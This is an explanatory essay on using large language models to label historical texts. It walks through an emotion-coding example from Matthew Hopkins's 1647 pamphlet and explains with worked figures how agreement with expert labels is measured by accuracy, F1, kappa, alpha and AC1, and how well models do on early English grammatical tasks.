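# Large language models as annotators of historical texts: measuring their reliability against expert labels

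## How historical texts are coded, by people and by language models

Annotation, which social scientists also call coding, means assigning each unit of text a label from a fixed set of categories. For example, a historian who wants to know whether pamphlets grew angrier during the English Civil War cannot count anger directly. Someone has to read each pamphlet and record whether it is angry, so that the historian can count the labels.

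Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers now use them to label historical texts. The researcher sends the model instructions and a text, and the model returns a label. Researchers can therefore label a corpus (a body of texts gathered for study) that is too large for any team to read. To check whether the labels are good enough, they usually compare some of them with expert labels, which come from people with specialist knowledge of the sources.

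When a language model codes historical texts, it takes over only the annotation step. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (Karjus, 2026) describes the usual process, in which researchers start with a question, choose sources, divide them into units, write a codebook, annotate the units, analyze the annotations statistically and interpret the results. Most of the decisions that determine what a label means are made before the model is involved.

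### One paragraph, from pamphlet to table

In 1647 Matthew Hopkins, a leading figure in the East Anglian witch-hunt of the preceding years, published *The Discovery of Witches*, a short defence of his methods. The pamphlet consists of numbered "queries", or objections to what he did, each followed by his answer. In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) examined one paragraph of it closely after asking OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 to label the emotions in it.

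Johansen and colleagues took the text from Early English Books Online, a digital collection of early printed books. They then divided it into units, the pieces of text that each receive their own label or labels. A unit can be a word, a sentence, a letter or a whole newspaper article. They split the text at line breaks, a common shortcut with large collections, but it worked badly here. One unit opens in the middle of Hopkins's answer to Query 4, where accused women inform on one another, twenty-nine people are condemned at once, and some hang for "sending the Devill like a Beare to kill him". It ends partway through Query 5, which objects that many poor people stand condemned for marks that are only warts or piles. The unit therefore contains two opposed positions, the second of which Hopkins wrote down in order to refute it.

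The codebook defines each label and sets out the rules for applying it. For this exercise the categories were anger, fear, joy, love, sadness and surprise, with irony added because it was so much a part of seventeenth-century rhetoric. A list of names leaves much undecided. A usable entry for anger would define it, give a clear example and a borderline one, and specify whose anger counts, whether the author's, that of a person the author quotes, or the reader's. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, give a good example from educational research, which grades how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, and a goal that names the day of the tutorial and the five articles to read for it scores 2. Coders can compare new texts with examples like these.

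For the Hopkins paragraph the model returned sadness and no anger. The three researchers had chosen anger and fear. They point to the phrase "the like damnable practise", which is hostile to the accused, and to the bear, which is a threat from the Devil. Hopkins shows no regret over the executions and treats them as proof that his methods work. Whatever sadness the paragraph contains comes from Query 5, the objection he is about to answer. In the final table, all of this shrinks to a few digits:

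| Unit | Year | Labels from | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins, end of Query 4 and start of Query 5 | 1647 | Johansen and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same | 1647 | GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With thousands of such rows, a historian can plot anger by year or compare royalist with parliamentary authors, but cannot tell from the rows alone which 0s are wrong.

Johansen and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how often models make mistakes. They also consulted the whole pamphlet and modern scholarship on Hopkins, while the model had only the fragment. They accept that the missing context may explain much of the mistake. A person who saw only the fragment might also have chosen sadness.

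### Who counts as an expert

Expertise on a source takes more than a doctorate. Johansen and colleagues want a coder to know, before labeling a text, when and where it was written, what its author wanted and where the author stood in society, and how the surviving collection came together and what it lacks. Historians call this source criticism, and it matters even for ordinary labels. For example, a coder who knows that polemical pamphlets set out objections in order to answer them will not mistake pity expressed in an objection for Hopkins's own.

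Many studies use people with less specific knowledge. Students and research assistants can learn a codebook and apply it with care, but may know little about the texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), doctoral students in political science, coded texts from 14 published studies in their field for *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They say they are not experts on all 14 subjects. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on an online platform, cost less and usually have less training and less reason to concentrate. In that 2026 study, language models matched the doctoral students' labels considerably more often than crowd workers did.

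The gap between experts and crowd workers is not always wide, however. *LLMs as Annotators*, by Zhao, Siro and Hollink, used excerpts from Dutch newspapers of 1890 to 1941 in which experts and crowd workers had marked whether a particular word was offensive in its context. After the least consistent annotators were removed, agreement was 0.58 among the experts and 0.51 among the crowd workers, on a scale (Krippendorff's alpha) where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Even the experts were far from unanimous. But both groups were asked to judge offence by present-day standards, and knowledge of the 1890s may help less with that than with deciding what a writer of the 1890s meant.

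An expert label is therefore a judgement, and often a summary of several. Karjus advises matching the reference annotators to the kind of judgement the labels should represent. A model may be asked to imitate a specialist, to imitate a defined group of readers, or to reproduce the spread of opinion among those readers, and it may do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

### The same task as a prompt

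A prompt, the text that a researcher sends to a model, often has two parts. The system prompt contains the context, the codebook rules and the form of the answer, which stay the same for every unit, and the user prompt contains the unit itself. The model then computes a probable continuation. If the instructions allow only "yes" or "no", the continuation is normally one of those words, and the researcher records it as the label. Fang and colleagues stress that the most likely continuation is not necessarily the correct label.

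In zero-shot prompting the instructions contain no labelled example. A zero-shot prompt for the Hopkins paragraph could read:

> The text below is a paragraph from an English book of the seventeenth century. Does the author express anger, meaning hostility or indignation towards a person, a group or an act? Ignore feelings that belong only to people whom the author quotes or answers. Reply with "yes" or "no".
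>
> Text: [the paragraph]

The one-shot version adds a single solved case before the text:

> The text below is a paragraph from an English book of the seventeenth century. Does the author express anger, meaning hostility or indignation towards a person, a group or an act? Ignore feelings that belong only to people whom the author quotes or answers. Reply with "yes" or "no".
>
> Example: "Some will cry out that this tax is a wicked theft. I answer that it is lawful and moderate." Correct reply: no.
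>
> Text: [the paragraph]

Few-shot prompting supplies several such cases. The example here demonstrates the rule about quoted opponents, which is hard to apply to the Hopkins paragraph, though adding an example does not always improve the labels. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Brown and colleagues (2020), who showed that a model could do a new task from instructions and examples in its input, without further training. Older classifiers needed hand-labelled texts for each new set of categories.

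Because prompts are written in ordinary language, researchers can reuse the guidelines they wrote for people. Zhao and colleagues did this for the Dutch newspapers. They marked a word, supplied the excerpt around it and asked whether the word was potentially offensive by current standards. They sent each excerpt as a separate request so that no answer could affect the next. Karjus points out that an ordinary chat window is a poor tool for this work because it carries earlier messages forward, often runs with high randomness and adds instructions that the user cannot see.

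### Why old texts may be harder

Spelling is the most visible obstacle. *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (2025) cites an atlas of late medieval English that records 45 forms of "it", 64 of "she" and more than 500 of "through". In Hopkins's text, "warts" is spelled "wretts". Old vocabulary and sentence structure modelled on Latin also make historical texts unlike the modern prose that dominates training data.

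However, models can sometimes interpret unfamiliar text. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) reports that historical Italian was hard for models to predict word by word, but that they largely preserved its meaning. Tichý and colleagues tested 48 models on nine linguistic tasks in English and likewise found high agreement with reference labels on several tasks, including some on historical varieties. Odd spelling alone may be a smaller problem for current models than it was for earlier software.

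Transcription can introduce errors before a model receives the text. Optical character recognition (OCR), the automatic conversion of page images into text, misreads worn type and confuses lines. According to *A Reproducible Universal Dependencies-Style Pipeline for Katharevousa Greek Parliamentary Text* (2026), such errors, together with stray line breaks and inconsistent metadata, can distort the unit of analysis, as the bad cut did with Hopkins. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) compares a conventional recognition model with a newer, general model that handles both images and text, using eighteenth-century print. The general model tended to produce plausible wording, and sometimes modernised the text without indicating the change. Readers are less likely to notice a fluent but wrong sentence than garbled letters, so these errors can enter the corpus undetected.

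Words also change meaning while keeping the same form. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) gives the examples of "nice", which once meant foolish, and "boor", which once meant a peasant. A coder who reads "boor" as an insult in a record from 1600 will label the entry as contemptuous when the clerk was noting an occupation.

The last difficulty comes more from the model than from the text. Johansen and colleagues argue that models project modern notions onto the past because most of their training data comes from recent decades. For example, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), citing earlier work, report in *HALTT* that models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been offensive. When they built a dictionary of slurs with innocent older senses, they hid each word from the model and showed it only the definitions. Telling a model to adopt the outlook of the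 period is probably a weak remedy. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found no evidence that such instructions alone yield convincing period prose. This result bears on annotation only indirectly, because writing in a period voice is a different task from labelling.

Creanga and Dinu (2026) measured a bias of this kind in *Who Warmed the Archives?*. They asked six models to score the temperature in German weather reports from 1500 to 2000 on a scale from −3 to +3, and compared the results with climate historians' scores. As the reports became more recent, every model's scores shifted towards warmth relative to the historians' scores, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. This trend explains only a small part of the total error, but a historian comparing centuries would mistake it for a change in the climate. Creanga and Dinu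 attribute it to a present-day assumption about warming, because the trend persisted when they removed explicit dates from the reports for four of the models. That explanation is less certain than the trend, since old spelling still indicates a report's age.

### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if another competent coder using the same codebook would assign the same ones. They are valid if they capture the concept the historian wants to study.

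A coding rule can easily be reliable without being valid. If the rule is to code anger wherever the word "damnable" occurs, all coders will get the same result, but they will miss most angry pamphlets and include calm sermons on damnation. Judging whether the author is hostile comes closer to the concept but requires more interpretation, so coders will differ more often. Nakamura and colleagues regard this tension as inherent in text annotation. In their view, a codebook that is both usable and valid keeps some ambiguity, which is concentrated in certain texts.

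Agreement between a model and an expert does not prove that their labels are valid. Tichý and colleagues write that it measures "conformity to an operational definition". If the codebook doesn't specify whose feelings to code, a model and a historian might both label the Hopkins paragraph as sad because it describes hangings, and their agreement would not show how Hopkins felt. Agreement among models is even weaker evidence. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that model annotators tend to agree with one another more than people do, and warns that on contested subjects such as hate speech, this uniformity can hide important differences of opinion.

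Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. The model may be wrong, the expert may be wrong, or the text may support both readings, and researchers cannot tell which from the two labels alone. Johansen and colleagues had to go back to the pamphlet in the case of Hopkins.

### The studies that raised expectations

Much of the early enthusiasm came from research on modern politics. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave the same codebooks to ChatGPT and to crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The 6,183 texts were tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media companies moderate content. With no examples in its prompt, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers and cost roughly a thirtieth as much.

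Accuracy here meant agreement with trained political science students, measured only on texts where two students had chosen the same label, so the model could not score as more accurate than the students. It was more consistent than they were. Two runs of ChatGPT on its less random setting agreed on 97% of texts, compared with 79% for pairs of students and 56% for pairs of crowd workers. But running one program twice is closer to asking the same person again than to asking a second person, so the 97% is little evidence of whether another competent coder would agree.

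In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) avoided the need for human reference labels by choosing a task with known answers, guessing a politician's party from a single tweet. On 500 American tweets, GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the majority vote of three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields and 85.4% for the majority vote of the crowd workers. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with students' labels, because the known answers made it possible for the model to score higher than the experts, and it did. More recent models have also done well on political texts. In a study by Nakamura and colleagues, all but an older, weaker model agreed with the doctoral students about as often as the students agreed with each other.

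Historical sources differ from Törnberg's tweets in ways that matter for his result. A tweet is a complete message in present-day language, and his prompt told the model the country, the election and the dates. The Hopkins paragraph was in the English of 1647 and was missing its beginning. Party membership is also on public record, but no record shows whether Hopkins was angry. When the expert's reading is the only reference, no one can show that a model outperforms it, and any departure from that reading counts as an error until someone rechecks the source. Törnberg cautioned that the model might not perform as well on other annotation tasks, and that researchers still need to validate a model on their own task.

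## Calculating agreement between a model and an expert

Several measures summarize how often a model's labels match an expert's, and they can give very different impressions of the same labels.

Suppose a historian is looking for irony in seventeenth-century pamphlets. An expert reads 500 paragraphs and labels 40 of them ironic. The model finds 24 of those 40 and misses the other 16. It also labels 36 paragraphs ironic that the expert did not. A confusion matrix, the table that counts how often each expert label met each model label, looks like this:

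| | Model: irony | Model: not irony | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: irony | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Expert: not irony | 36 | 424 | 460 |
| Total | 60 | 440 | 500 |

Papers on machine learning call the 24 texts "true positives", the 16 "false negatives", the 36 "false positives" and the 424 "true negatives". "Positive" means only that the model applied the label, and "true" means that the model's answer matches the expert's.

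### Accuracy and its baseline

Accuracy is the share of all texts on which the two labels match:

> Accuracy = (24 + 424) / 500 = 0.896

The model's accuracy of almost 90% is lower than that of a rule that labels every paragraph "not irony" without reading any of them. The rule matches the expert on 460 of 500 paragraphs, or 92%. Compared with the rule, the model gains 24 matches on paragraphs that both it and the expert label as irony, but loses 36 on paragraphs that only the model labels as irony.

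A simple rule of this kind is a baseline, and accuracy means little without one. If half of the paragraphs were ironic, a constant answer would score 0.50, and 0.896 would be impressive. The number of categories matters too. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out that two people who choose labels at random, with each label equally likely, will agree on half of the texts if there are two categories and on a third if there are three. An accuracy of 0.70 is therefore a better result with seven emotions than with a yes-or-no question.

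### Precision, recall and F1

Precision and recall each concern a single category. Precision is the share of the model's irony labels that are right, and recall is the share of the expert's ironic paragraphs that the model found:

> Precision = 24 / (24 + 36) = 0.40
>
> Recall = 24 / (24 + 16) = 0.60

According to the expert's labels, three in five of the paragraphs that the model calls ironic are not, and the model misses two in five of those that are. Which error is worse depends on the project. A historian who plans to read every paragraph that the model selects can tolerate low precision, since reading 60 paragraphs and discarding 36 is still much less work than reading all 500. Low recall is a bigger problem for that historian, who will never see the 16 missed cases.

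F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

> F1 = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A rule that labels everything ironic has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.08. The ordinary average of those is 0.54, which is far too high, while F1 is 0.15. The earlier F1 of 0.48 can also be calculated as 2 × 24 / (2 × 24 + 36 + 16), which leaves out the 424 true negatives.

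The same calculation works for "not irony". Precision is 424/440, or 0.964, recall is 424/460, or 0.922, and F1 is 0.942. Macro F1 is the plain average over the categories, while weighted F1 counts each category in proportion to the number of texts the expert put in it:

> Macro F1 = (0.48 + 0.942) / 2 = 0.71
>
> Weighted F1 = (40 × 0.48 + 460 × 0.942) / 500 = 0.91

Here is how the model compares with the two constant rules:

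| Measure | Model | Always "not irony" | Always "irony" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Precision for irony | 0.40 | undefined | 0.08 |
| Recall for irony | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| F1 for irony | 0.48 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Macro F1 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Weighted F1 is nearly as misleading as accuracy here, because 92% of the weight goes to the category that the historian is not studying. Macro F1 places the model well above both rules, but it averages a good result with a poor one, so a reader who sees only 0.71 can't tell that most of the irony labels are wrong. The problem grows with the number of categories. If nine categories have an F1 of 0.95 and a tenth has 0.30, the macro F1 is 0.89, which would mislead someone whose argument depends on the tenth. Researchers should therefore report precision, recall and the number of expert cases for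 every category.

### Which labels the model mixes up

Per-category figures reveal which labels are weak, but not what the model chose instead. For that, a reader needs the confusion matrix. Artstein and Poesio constructed an example in which two coders sort 100 utterances from conversations into statements, requests for information, and checks, which ask the other speaker to confirm something:

| | Coder A: statement | Coder A: request | Coder A: check | Total |
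|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder B: statement | 46 | 6 | 0 | 52 |
| Coder B: request | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Coder B: check | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 46 | 44 | 10 | 100 |

The coders agree on 88 utterances. Coder A labelled the other 12 "request". If A were a model and B an expert, recall for checks would be only 10/16, or 0.63, and precision for requests would be 32/44, or 0.73. Both scores would be low because the model applied "request" too broadly. A researcher could respond by rewriting the definition of "request" in the codebook.

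Sometimes the research question doesn't depend on a distinction that the model handles poorly. If requests and checks can count as one category, half of the disagreements disappear. Artstein and Poesio warn, however, that merging categories after annotation is not equivalent to using fewer categories from the start, since coders might have treated borderline cases differently.

A single grid does not work when one text can have several labels, as the Hopkins paragraph had both anger and fear. The simplest solution is a separate yes-or-no table for each label. Averaging raw agreement over all the labels can overstate reliability. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) illustrates this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Coders may disagree about which animal it shows, but they will all agree that it contains no horse, cow or sheep, so every irrelevant animal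 on the list raises their average agreement. A long list of emotions that almost never occur in a corpus has the same effect.

### How much forty cases can show

The model found 24 of 40 ironic paragraphs. With a different random sample from the same pamphlets it might have done better or worse. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true value about 95% of the time. For a proportion p based on n cases, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

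> (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.60 and n = 40, the interval is centred on 0.591 and extends 0.145 in each direction, so recall lies between about 0.45 and 0.74. The test can't distinguish a model that finds less than half of the irony from one that finds nearly three quarters.

The n for recall is 40, the number of ironic paragraphs, because the other 460 contain no information about recall. For precision, n is 60, the number of paragraphs that the model labelled ironic, and the interval is 0.29 to 0.53. Accuracy uses all 500 paragraphs and has an interval of 0.87 to 0.92. It is the least useful of the three measures, but its narrower interval may help to explain its appeal.

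The confidence interval for recall narrows slowly as the sample grows. With 1,000 paragraphs, 80 of them ironic, and the same recall, the interval would be 0.49 to 0.70. To estimate recall to within five percentage points, the expert would need about 370 ironic paragraphs and, if 8% are ironic, would have to read about 4,600 randomly sampled paragraphs to find them. Small differences between models are also hard to establish. A second model that found 28 of the 40 ironic paragraphs would not be clearly better than the first, even if those 28 included all 24 that the first model found.

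The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar interval here but fails when p is near 0 or 1. If an expert found ten cases of a category and the model identified all ten, that formula would give an interval from 1 to 1, implying no uncertainty despite the small sample. The Wilson interval would run from 0.72 to 1.

### Agreement beyond chance

Accuracy should be reported with a baseline. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha already include one, because they measure how far agreement exceeds the level expected from the label frequencies alone.

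Cohen's kappa starts from how often each coder uses each label. The expert called 8% of the paragraphs ironic and the model called 12% ironic. If the model had scattered its labels at random, the two would both say "irony" on 0.08 × 0.12, or 0.0096, of the paragraphs, and both say "not irony" on 0.92 × 0.88, or 0.8096. The expected agreement is the sum, 0.8192. Kappa then compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

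> Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
>
> = (0.896 − 0.8192) / (1 − 0.8192) = 0.0768 / 0.1808 = 0.42

The rule that never says "irony" has an observed agreement of 0.92 and an expected agreement of 0.92, so its kappa is 0.

Alpha uses disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The observed disagreement is (16 + 36) / 500, or 0.104. For the expected disagreement, put all 1,000 labels, the expert's and the model's, into one pool. A hundred of them say "irony" and 900 say "not irony". The chance that two labels drawn from the pool will differ is 2 × 100 × 900 / (1,000 × 999), or 0.1802:

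> Alpha = 1 − 0.104 / 0.1802 = 0.42

The two coefficients are almost identical here, at 0.425 and 0.423, but they handle bias differently. The model used the irony label 60 times and the expert only 40. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own label frequencies, so the disagreement this difference causes lowers kappa less than it lowers alpha, which uses the pooled labels. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooling for testing whether others could reproduce a set of labels, because a coder's overuse of a category makes the labels less reproducible. They add that the choice rarely makes much difference in practice. Readers should still check which coefficient a paper used, since "kappa" can refer to more than one. Fleiss' kappa, for three or more coders, pools the labels and is closer to alpha than to Cohen's kappa.

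Alpha can also handle any number of coders, missing data, and categories that differ by varying degrees. On the seven-point temperature scale that Creanga and Dinu used for German weather reports, confusing −3 with −2 is a smaller mistake than confusing −3 with +3, and alpha can penalize it less. But the researcher has to choose how to measure that difference, and the choice can determine the result. Artstein and Poesio had coders mark which stretch of a dialogue a phrase referred back to. For the same markings, alpha was as high as 0.999 when they measured each stretch by its position in the whole dialogue and as low as 0.122 when they measured it from the phrase itself.

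### Why F1 and kappa are not comparable

The same irony labels have an F1 of 0.48, a macro F1 of 0.71 and a kappa of 0.42. If three papers each reported a different one of these figures, a reader might well conclude that the model with the 0.71 was the best.

For two categories, alpha equals twice the macro F1 minus one, apart from alpha's small correction for sample size. In the irony example, 2 × 0.711 − 1 = 0.42. A macro F1 of 0.50 corresponds to an alpha of 0, which means no agreement beyond chance. If one paper reports a macro F1 of 0.75 on a yes-or-no task and another reports an alpha of 0.55, the second result is slightly better on this scale, because a macro F1 of 0.75 corresponds to an alpha of 0.50. With three or more categories there is no fixed conversion, so the only safe way to compare results is to recalculate both measures from the confusion matrices.

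*F-measure* (2025) shows that kappa approaches the F1 of a single category as the number of true negatives grows and the other three cells of the confusion matrix stay the same. Suppose the historian adds 4,500 paragraphs of plain prose that both the expert and the model label "not irony". F1 for irony remains 0.48, but accuracy rises to 0.99 and kappa rises from 0.42 to 0.47, although the model has become no better at recognizing irony. So even comparing two kappas can mislead if one corpus contains much more easy material than the other.

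### The dispute over rare categories

In practice, a larger share of non-ironic texts usually brings more false labels with it, and then kappa falls. Imagine that the model always finds 60% of ironic paragraphs and always mislabels about 8% of the others, as it did in the example. Only the prevalence of irony, the share of texts that belong to the category, changes:

| Prevalence of irony | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 for irony | Kappa | AC1 |
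|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 8% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 2% | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.91 |

As irony becomes rarer, accuracy rises and kappa falls, even though the model's error rates on ironic and non-ironic paragraphs stay the same. An accuracy or kappa score from a corpus full of irony therefore does not carry over to one where irony is rare. The last column shows an alternative coefficient, discussed below.

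The same pattern appears among human coders. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students agreed on average on 90% of texts when labeling commercial issues, with an alpha of 0.37, and on 88% when labeling fiscal policy, with an alpha of 0.73. In all four tasks where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, including commercial issues, raw agreement was above 85% and alpha was below 0.45. Alpha is also unstable for such categories. Each task had only 100 texts, and Nakamura and colleagues warn that a single changed label can shift alpha sharply. For example, if an expert and a model both mark the same two paragraphs out of 100 as ironic, alpha is 1. If the model misses one of them, alpha falls to 0.66.

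Some statisticians regard high agreement with a low kappa as a paradox, and a defect of the measure. Kilem Gwet proposed a replacement called AC1. Its formula has the same form as kappa's, but with a different estimate of chance agreement. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, explain the reasoning behind it. Kappa assumes that chance could affect every text. Gwet assumes instead that coders are certain about some texts and toss a coin for the rest, so that chance agreement can arise only where at least one of them is guessing. Nobody can observe how many texts those are. Gwet estimates the number from the balance of the labels, on the grounds that an even split may be a sign of guessing. If q is the average share of texts that the two coders put in the category, the result for a yes-or-no task is:

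> Expected agreement for AC1 = 2 × q × (1 − q) = 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18
>
> AC1 = (0.896 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.87

AC1 therefore stays much closer to raw agreement. Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, tested it on psychiatric diagnoses. For one personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of cases. Kappa ranged from 0.57 to 1 and AC1 from 0.76 to 1. They argued that AC1 better matched the agreement clinicians could see. The gap between the two measures can be even wider when many of the codes are rare. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), two coders applied ten yes-or-no codes to 1,482 posts by people protesting against the loss of an older chatbot model. Their average agreement was 94.9%. Average AC1 was 0.93, while kappa and alpha were both around 0.51. The study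 used AC1 as its main measure because several codes were very rare, but it also reported precision and recall.

Vach and Gerke object that AC1 corrects for chance agreement using 2 × q × (1 − q), which is the probability that two independent coders with the same habits would *disagree*. This makes AC1 rise as a category becomes rarer, the opposite of what a correction for chance should do. In their most telling example, two raters each say "yes" 90% of the time and never say "no" to the same item, which is the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. In the irony example, the rule that never assigns the label "irony" has an AC1 of 0.91, higher than the model's 0.87.

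For a historian interested in a rare category, that seems decisive against using AC1 as the main measure. Artstein and Poesio argue that a low kappa is justified when one category is very common, because reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and coders can then agree often without distinguishing anything. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) cites a similar reply to Gwet by Kraemer and colleagues, who note that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the cases hardly differ from one another. AC1's supporters are still right that a low kappa does not mean most of the labels are wrong, since 448 of the 500 irony labels match the expert's.

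Menzner and Leidner think no coefficient is correct for all purposes. Aircraft inspectors, for example, leave almost every box on a defect list empty, and their agreement on the empty boxes is valuable information. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting it with the raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. Choosing in advance matters most, because with rare categories a researcher can nearly always find a coefficient that looks good. They also show that a coefficient pooled across many labels gives each label a weight of 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is its prevalence. A label on half of the texts counts about 25 times as much as one on 1% of them, so the pooled alpha can be high even when the annotations for the rare label are almost worthless.

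### What counts as good enough

Under Krippendorff's widely used thresholds, researchers may rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80, should draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80, and should discard anything lower. The irony labels fall well below 0.667, even allowing for sampling error. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.30 to 0.55 for their kappa.

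Agreement between human annotators often falls below the 0.80 and 0.667 thresholds too. Of the 14 tasks that Nakamura and colleagues coded, only one had an alpha above 0.80 among the doctoral students, and only three were above 0.667. The students had no training or pilot round, so a practised team would probably have done better. The experts who judged offensive words in Dutch newspapers reached 0.58. To reach 0.80 on such a task, a model would have to agree with one expert more than the experts agreed with each other. Whether a model could replace one of the annotators is a separate question, and answering it requires labels from several people.

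The thresholds have rather little evidence behind them. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the figure of 0.80 to a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences. He observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant when reliability was below 0.80, which is a rule of thumb from experience with one kind of analysis. Krippendorff also held that the required level should depend on how serious a wrong conclusion would be. Artstein and Poesio found in their own projects that only values above 0.80 ensured labels of reasonable quality. However, they doubted that one cutoff could suit every purpose, and noted that others had built useful collections at about 0.70.

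In another common scale, by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". They offered no evidence for the boundaries. Some researchers apply the same words to AC1, a practice Vach and Gerke call whitewashing. The irony labels would then be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

Krippendorff's remark also applies only when the disagreements are random, a condition researchers often forget. To test what happens when they are not, Reidsma and Carletta generated artificial data with known correct labels, added two kinds of simulated coding error, and trained a classifier on the result. Random errors did little harm, even when kappa was low. But when the simulated coder overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, and its measured performance was better than its true performance. Where the true pattern in the data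 was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.80.

Their experiment tested the training of classifiers, but they expected systematic errors to affect other uses of coded data as well. Such errors could mislead a historian. If most of the model's 36 false irony labels fell on royalist pamphlets, royalist authors would appear more ironic than they were. If the same errors were spread evenly over both sides, the comparison would be much less distorted, but alpha would still be 0.42.

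## Tests on grammatical and descriptive categories

Grammatical and descriptive labels leave much less room for interpretation than a judgment about whether Matthew Hopkins was angry. The rules of grammar mostly determine whether the Old English word "handa" is singular or plural, and a dictionary or an official classification settles many other labels. Competent readers seldom disagree about such categories, so tests on them show fairly directly whether a model can interpret old language.

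Tichý and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. Five of their nine tasks use English from before 1800. They marked one word at a time and supplied the surrounding text, so the models did not have to find the relevant words.

| Task | Material | Best accuracy | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing spelling | 7,489 words from 15 texts, 1500–1650 | 97.98% | 74% for leaving every word unchanged |
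| Tagging parts of speech | 5,681 words and punctuation marks from 15 letters, 1690–1784 | about 97% | 94% for CLAWS, an older tagging program |
| Identifying four nouns | Middle English prose | over 99% | 93% and 99% for two human annotators |
| Finding dictionary headwords | 2,846 words from Old English sermons | 98.74% | about 72% for a rule-based program on another text by the same author |
| Deciding singular or plural | Twelve Old English nouns | about 98% | 61% for a small model |

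These are the best scores from many runs on the same texts. Because the winning model was picked after seeing the scores, a historian who used it on new texts should expect slightly lower accuracy. Only eight of the 48 models did all nine tasks, and two of the most expensive, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did only one, on present-day conversation.

### Spelling and grammar

Normalizing a text means modernizing its spelling without replacing its words, so "fallynge" becomes "falling" but "hath" stays "hath". The samples included sermons, literature, schoolbooks, official documents and private letters. Of the 7,489 words, 5,548 needed no change, so a program that changed nothing would score 74%. The best model, GLM-5.2, left about 151 mismatches. Even if all of them were among the 1,941 words that needed changing, the model would have got 92% of those right, so the words that needed no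 change do not explain its score.

The lowest score on this task, 32.35%, came from gpt-oss-120b and is a poor measure of the model's ability to read Tudor English. The model filled the answer field with labels such as "no_change" instead of the word itself, and sometimes gave the expected spelling only in its explanation.

It is hard to say how much better current models are than earlier software. Tichý and colleagues cite an accuracy of 46% for the best single method in a 2018 study of early English letters. Leaving every spelling unchanged scores 74% on their own texts, so the two figures probably measure accuracy differently. The older study may have scored only words with non-standard spellings.

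The eighteenth-century letters allow a closer comparison because other researchers had already tested older tools on them. The writers ranged from paupers to nobles, and some of the spelling is irregular ("my grat destress"). The models had to tag each word using CLAWS7, a detailed scheme that separates singular from plural nouns and the past tense "gave" from the past participle "stolen". The letters contain 139 different tags. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached about 97% accuracy, but the top macro F1 was about 87%.

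Rare tags cause most of that difference because macro F1 gives each one as much weight as the tag for ordinary nouns. Errors on rare tags matter to a historian studying an unusual construction, though not to one counting nouns.

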